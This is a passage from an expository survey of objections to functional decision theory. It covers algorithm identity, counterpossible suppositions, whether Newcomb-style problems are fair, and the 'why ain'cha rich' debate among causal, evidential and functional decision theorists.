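MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If the sign means "negative" there, the foreign calculator works out a sum and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms, but if it means "positive", they run the same one. MacAskill thinks that no further fact decides between these descriptions. If so, no fact decides whether a predictor's simulation runs your algorithm, and FDT recommends one-boxing or two-boxing depending on the interpretation.

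Armstrong replies that the two calculators need only correspond. If your simulation says "une boîte" when you say "one box", you can still work out what follows from your saying it. Heighn adds that the foreign calculator must find the ordinary sum before it can negate it, so both calculators depend on that sum. A reader asked why it couldn't be the other way round, with our calculator finding the negated sum and dropping the minus sign. This hardly matters for FDT, because on either description a different sum would change both displays, so the example doesn't produce the conflicting verdicts that MacAskill wants.

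His other example is more troubling. Most accounts of computation say that a physical system computes something if its states can be mapped onto the steps of the computation, and there are many such mappings. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's procedure, then supposing that the procedure gave a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too. Demski agrees that an acceptable account of computation must avoid this, and calls the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He thinks we need one anyway, because whether a creature is suffering seems to depend on which computations it performs.

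*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* extends the objection to procedures that are similar but not identical, such as those of two brothers or of successive versions of an AI model. Letting the agent ask what she would *expect* another procedure to do if she learned that hers gave a certain output amounts to a form of EDT that ignores observations, and it advises against smoking in the smoking lesion. Restricting the question to other algorithms doesn't help, the blogger argues, because we can add an algorithm that checks for the lesion and, if it finds it, both damages people's health and inclines them to smoke. The agent's refraining is evidence about that algorithm's output, so she refrains. FDT needs a kind of similarity that is more than correlation between outputs, and its defenders haven't supplied one.

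### Supposing a different output

Several of these disputes stem from FDT's instruction to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most agents never need to suppose anything impossible. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to one particular function, or to whichever function I would have in the imagined situation. On the second reading, "if my algorithm had recommended two boxes" describes a possible world in which I reason differently. Kocurek, who favors CDT, thinks this reading still gives FDT's verdicts on Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. Schwarz had asked in 2018 why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't use something like it.

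The second reading seems to change the verdict on Procreation. If the man supposes that he himself reasoned differently, his father still follows FDT and still has a son, so the man should stay childless. But this reading also puts cooperation with a twin in doubt, since an agent might suppose that her own procedure was different while her twin's stayed the same. Defenders would have to explain why the supposition changes the twin's procedure but not the father's.

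Some agents can't use this escape because they are certain which function they run. An AI system that has read its own source code may be one, as may a theorist who is sure that she would follow FDT whatever it recommended. Schwarz argues that such an agent's probabilities become incoherent when she supposes that her function outputs, say, "two-box", although it actually outputs "one-box". Under that supposition, she is certain that the output is "two-box", but she also remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that it is "one-box".

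Kocurek responds by separating the logical words the agent uses from those the theorist uses to describe her. An agent who supposes a contradiction gives "A and not A" a probability of 1 in her own vocabulary. The theorist's "not" keeps its ordinary meaning, and the axioms of probability still hold when stated with it. An agent who supposes that a sum has a different answer is then considering a reading of the symbols that makes the claim true, and seeing what else is true on that reading. Kocurek admits that there are a vast number of such readings and that context has to determine which are reasonable. Two FDT agents who agree on every fact about a predictor could therefore disagree about how many boxes to take.

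## Objections that the cases are unfair, incoherent or underspecified

MacAskill and Schwarz accept the test problems but dispute FDT's verdicts on them. Other critics reject the problems themselves, complaining that a case rewards irrational people, contradicts itself, or leaves out something the verdict depends on.

### Riches reserved for the irrational

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they're so smart, they aren't rich. In *Why ain'cha rich?* (1981), Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because before they chose, the predictor had already set it aside for people who would choose irrationally. He called this "pre-rewarding" irrationality to make clear that the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward.

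Lewis hoped one-boxers would agree that a good enough predictor can make people rich for being irrational, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concluded, with regret, that they can consistently deny it. They can do so even if the predictor fills the opaque box only when she forecasts the choice that EDT counts as irrational.

1. If EDT counts one-boxing as irrational, one-boxers almost always find the million and two-boxers almost never do. But then EDT recommends one-boxing.
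2. If EDT counts two-boxing as irrational, two-boxers almost always find the million. But then EDT recommends two-boxing.
3. If EDT counts neither as irrational, the box is always empty. But then two-boxing is better by $1,000, and EDT counts one-boxing as irrational.

Each possibility is contradictory, so the predictor can't follow this rule. EDT recommends any act for which the agent expects a large reward, so an EDT agent never knowingly turns down the better-paid choice, while a CDT agent does in Newcomb's problem. Lewis called the result a standoff.

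Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* continues the argument as a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. The predictor is 90% reliable, so Erica averages $900,000 and Chloe $101,000. Chloe reminds Erica of Fred, who once saw a million dollars in a transparent box and left the $1,000 behind. Erica had found that box empty, so Fred went home richer than she did. Erica thinks Fred chose badly and says that his winnings prove nothing, because he faced a different choice. Chloe replies that comparing her own winnings with Erica's is just as unfair, since Erica usually has a million dollars in front of her. She proposes comparing what one-boxing and two-boxing would earn if the same proportion of boxes were full.

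| How often the box is full | One-boxing averages | Two-boxing averages |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as one-boxers find | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 10%, as two-boxers find | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Two-boxing does better in both rows, but Chloe's method fails in an unstable problem. Suppose a predictor who is right 80% of the time leaves $100 behind whichever of two doors she expects the agent not to choose. Someone who always picks the black door averages $20 but would have averaged $80 by picking the white one. The same holds with the colours reversed, so the method rules out both choices. Chloe settles on a more complicated theory that links rationality to the wealth a choice creates rather than the wealth the chooser ends up with.

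In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) calls the two-boxers' reply the "opportunity defence". He argues that anyone who accepts the usual view of Frankfurt cases cannot use this defence. In these cases, a person acts for her own reasons, but a standby device would have made her do the same thing if she had not. On the usual view, the device takes away her opportunity to do otherwise. A two-boxer who rejects that view can keep the defence.

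### What counts as a fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some cases are unfair. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could reward everyone who follows it and punish everyone else, and this wouldn't show that the theory is any good. They argue that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is different because she doesn't care how people reach their decisions. She rewards anyone who predictably takes one box. (That includes followers of the alphabet, since "one-box" comes before "two-box".)

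They also say that we can explain a theory's success by saying the predictor rewards irrationality only if there is separate evidence that the theory is bad. Such evidence exists for alphabetical decision theory, which gives bad advice in almost every other problem. Against EDT they cite the smoking lesion, a problem they later call badly confused. Against a new theory such as FDT, the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the question in dispute.

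Yudkowsky and Soares informally define a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in that problem. A problem in which a predictor pays people for following a particular theory is therefore unfair. So is Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon pays people for what they would do in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every problem, but they say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair one in which functional decision theory (FDT) loses to a rival.

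Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their definition of a fair problem needs work. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on what people do, yet the FDT agent always loses while others can win. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare her with a CDT agent who faces a copy of himself, but they know of no general method for finding such counterpart cases. It is also unclear how to apply the definition to Drescher's weak predictor, who foresees a choice more easily if it follows from a short argument.

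Schwarz objects that this definition of a fair problem isn't neutral, because the theories disagree about what an outcome depends on. If dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem depends partly on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control, so the problem isn't fair. Schwarz argues that FDT does best only on a reading "tailored to FDT". He prefers to compare how theories do across many problems, however the agent came to face them. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do best in that comparison, but concedes that he can't prove it is the right one.

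Schwarz seems right that the definition can't settle the dispute. But it excludes the alphabetical predictor on any of these readings, so a two-boxer who likens her to Newcomb's predictor still has to say what the two have in common.

### When evidential agents end up poorer

Wells argues in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that wealth is evidence of rationality only if everyone has had the same opportunities. He then describes a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities and EDT agents still end up poorer than CDT agents.

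A fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, though paying gets her nothing extra. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay and then sets a light.

- If the box holds the check and she forecast that the agent would take it for free, she turns the light on.
- If the box holds the bill and she forecast that the agent would pay, she turns it off.
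- Otherwise, she tosses another coin to decide.

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to see it. If the predictor is infallible, these are EDT's values once the agent has looked.

| | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on and the agent pays, for example, the predictor foresaw the payment, so the lit light means the box holds the check. An EDT agent therefore pays for the box whatever the light shows. Before seeing the light, she expects to lose $2,000 on average if she pays for the box and to gain $1,000 if she takes it for free. So she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. An FDT agent should do the same, because her procedure's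 output cannot change the toss that filled the box.

An evidentialist can object that she would do as well as the CDT agent if she could bind herself to take the box for free. Wells answers that the CDT agent can't bind herself either and still does better.

Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells's story could describe any of four different problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. He also offers a case in which CDT agents have the same opportunities and do worse. In *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Weatherson takes Ahmed's main complaint to be that the two agents aren't in the same position when they decide whether to look, because each knows which theory she will follow afterwards. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer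 expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one, so if a difference in expectations makes the comparison unfair, one-boxers have to give up their taunt as well.

Weatherson also has a case that avoids the complaint. An agent sees how a fair coin lands and then says "up" or "down". A predictor who hasn't seen the coin has already forecast what the agent would say on each result. After hearing the answer, she guesses how the coin landed. If she had forecast that answer for both results or for neither, she guesses at random. The agent's payoffs are as follows.

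| Coin and answer | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

On heads, every theory recommends "up". On tails, an EDT agent expects the predictor to have foreseen her answer. Saying "down" would then reveal the coin and earn 44, while saying "up" would reveal nothing and earn 34 on average, so she says "down". Her average over heads and tails is 42. Gallow's version of CDT also recommends "up" on tails, so the predictor never learns how the coin landed, and the agent averages 127.

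If the prize of 400 were less than 60, the EDT agent would come out ahead. But the agent can win that prize only on heads, where the theories agree, so it plays no part in the one choice where they differ. Weatherson concludes that EDT's supporters can't coherently appeal to wealth. He leaves open whether supporters of theories like FDT can. A UDT agent would always say "up" when the prize is 400 and would say "down" on tails if the prize were below 60, because she compares whole policies. She can appeal to wealth consistently, but only because the appeal relies on the same measure of success as her theory.

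### Whether a prediction leaves room for a choice

If a perfect predictor fills a transparent box only for people who would leave the $1,000, nobody who would take both boxes can ever see it full. A reader of Schwarz's review argued on this basis that most of the situations in which CDT agents do better than FDT agents are logically impossible. The reader also pointed out that if such situations are rare, FDT agents do better on average. Schwarz replied that the predictors in his cases are very reliable but can make mistakes, so a two-boxer may occasionally find a full box. He grants that FDT agents do better on average in many cases, but doesn't think the average decides which theory is right.

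Most of the test problems still work if the predictor is fallible. In Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail, the predictor can be only slightly better than chance. You still choose your meal in a restaurant even if a friend can usually guess what you will order. Bomb is an exception, because FDT recommends the box with the bomb only if the predictor almost never errs. Weatherson prefers a nearly perfect predictor to a perfect one because he worries that if she could never be wrong, the agent's choice would come close to causing the earlier forecast.

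Stephen Maitzen and Garnett Wilson argued in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* (2003) that nobody can state the problem coherently. The predictor forecasts a choice made in certain circumstances, and those circumstances include her forecast of that choice. A full description of what she forecasts would therefore have to mention the forecast, which would have to mention the choice, and so on forever. But a merely good predictor doesn't need a full description. She can use a brain scan or the agent's past choices to forecast how many boxes the agent will take. Even when each party reasons about the other, the reasoning can end, as it does when two FairBots each find a finite proof that the other will cooperate.

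The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn raised an objection about the agent's beliefs about herself, which applies even if the predictor is fallible. Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so that someone who is still choosing between two acts can't assign them probabilities. One argument for this view concerns betting, the usual way to measure how strongly someone believes something. Suppose a diner choosing between cake and fruit can win $100 by betting $1 that she will have the cake. She will take the bet and eat the cake, so we can't tell from the bet what she expected to eat.

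This is a good reason not to use bets to measure someone's beliefs about what she will choose, but it doesn't show that she has no such beliefs. A smoker on her way to a party can think that she will probably smoke there and still be making up her mind. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) defends the view that people can predict their own choices while deliberating. Lewis took a middle position in *Why ain'cha rich?*, saying that someone who is still deliberating can't yet be sure what she will do.

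If Levi and Spohn are right that a deliberating agent can't assign probabilities to her own acts, Newcomb's problem survives almost unchanged. CDT recommends taking both boxes however likely the opaque box is to be full, and EDT needs only the probability that it is full given each act, which the predictor's record supplies. Unstable problems would change far more. In Death in Damascus, the agent's credence about where Death is depends on her credence about where she will go. Without the second credence, she can't settle at the point where she is indifferent between her options, and causal theorists lose their standard answer to such cases. Isaacs and Levinstein note that some versions of CDT already do without probabilities for acts.

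### What the stories leave out

Whether Newcomb's problem is unfair depends partly on how the predictor makes her prediction, which the story doesn't specify. Wells supposes that she scans the agent's brain for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have, and compares her to someone who fills the box for people with blue eyes. As with the eye-colour predictor described earlier, FDT recommends taking one box only if the property she scans for reflects how the agent reasons.

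Even CDT's verdict assumes that the choice can't affect what the predictor has already done. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, point out that if declining the $1,000 causes the predictor to have filled the box earlier, CDT also recommends one-boxing. They argue that this possibility puts causal theorists in a dilemma. Most people will rule out backward causation because of their beliefs about the world, since the predictor's record would be the same with or without it.

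Newcomb's problem also leaves unspecified how players are chosen. Suppose an infallible predictor invites everyone who would take both boxes, but only one in 10,000 of those who would take one. An invited EDT agent still takes one box, because she then expects $1,000,000. An FDT agent also considers how her procedure's output affects her chance of being invited. One-boxing has an expected value of 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $100, while two-boxing yields $1,000, so she takes both boxes. She would take one box if the predictor invited more than one in 1,000 one-boxers.

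Missing details matter most in cases with a common cause, because their statistics have to come from some population. If the smokers and non-smokers in the smoking lesion chose differently from the agent, their cancer rates may be weak evidence about her own risk. Murder Lesion similarly omits how the lesion makes people shoot. The problem is smallest in the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program, which specifies why the choices match. In the other cases, missing details are a bigger problem for FDT than for its rivals. Applying EDT requires knowing which statistics apply to the agent, and applying CDT requires knowing what her act can cause, but applying FDT also requires knowing why her act and the outcome are correlated.

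### How much a judgment about a case is worth

Professional philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.0% favored taking two boxes, 31.2% favored taking one, and about 30% favored neither answer. Two-boxers made up about 56% of those who took a side. In an earlier PhilPapers survey, only about 55% took a side, and about 60% of those were two-boxers. The small shift may reflect who answered. With opinion this divided, neither answer is secure enough to refute a theory.

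Judgments about cases also tend to follow people's theories. Schwarz says he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a verdict he finds problematic, and he suspects that Ahmed would say the same about EDT. If their judgments were independent of their theories, we would expect each of them to have found at least one case against his own theory by now. Judgments that go against a person's own theory are therefore better evidence. Egan thought it irrational to press the psychopath button although he did not reject two-boxing, and Elga found a problem for CDT while remaining a causal theorist.

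A case can also link a disputed judgment to a more widely shared one. In *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, Noonan accepts Ahmed's argument that anyone who takes both boxes should also press the psychopath button. Ahmed concludes that pressing is rational. Noonan holds the more common view that it plainly isn't, and concludes that two-boxing isn't either. He illustrates the link with another of Egan's cases, in which a box certainly contains a million dollars and a firebomb. Opening a second box, which holds $1,000, sets off the bomb if a predictor forecast that the agent would open both. Someone who opens both will almost certainly burn the million. Noonan's conclusion depends on the link between two-boxing and pressing, which Schwarz rejects.

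Some arguments for a theory don't depend on cases. Schwarz points to representation theorems such as Joyce's, which start from general conditions on preferences. Isaacs and Levinstein note that any sensible theory does best by its own measure of success, so the strongest objection from a case is one that makes that measure look foolish. They think Newcomb's problem doesn't do this to EDT, since people who follow EDT tend to end up rich. They describe instead a prisoner who pays a dollar to see more red lights and gets only weaker evidence of bad news in return.
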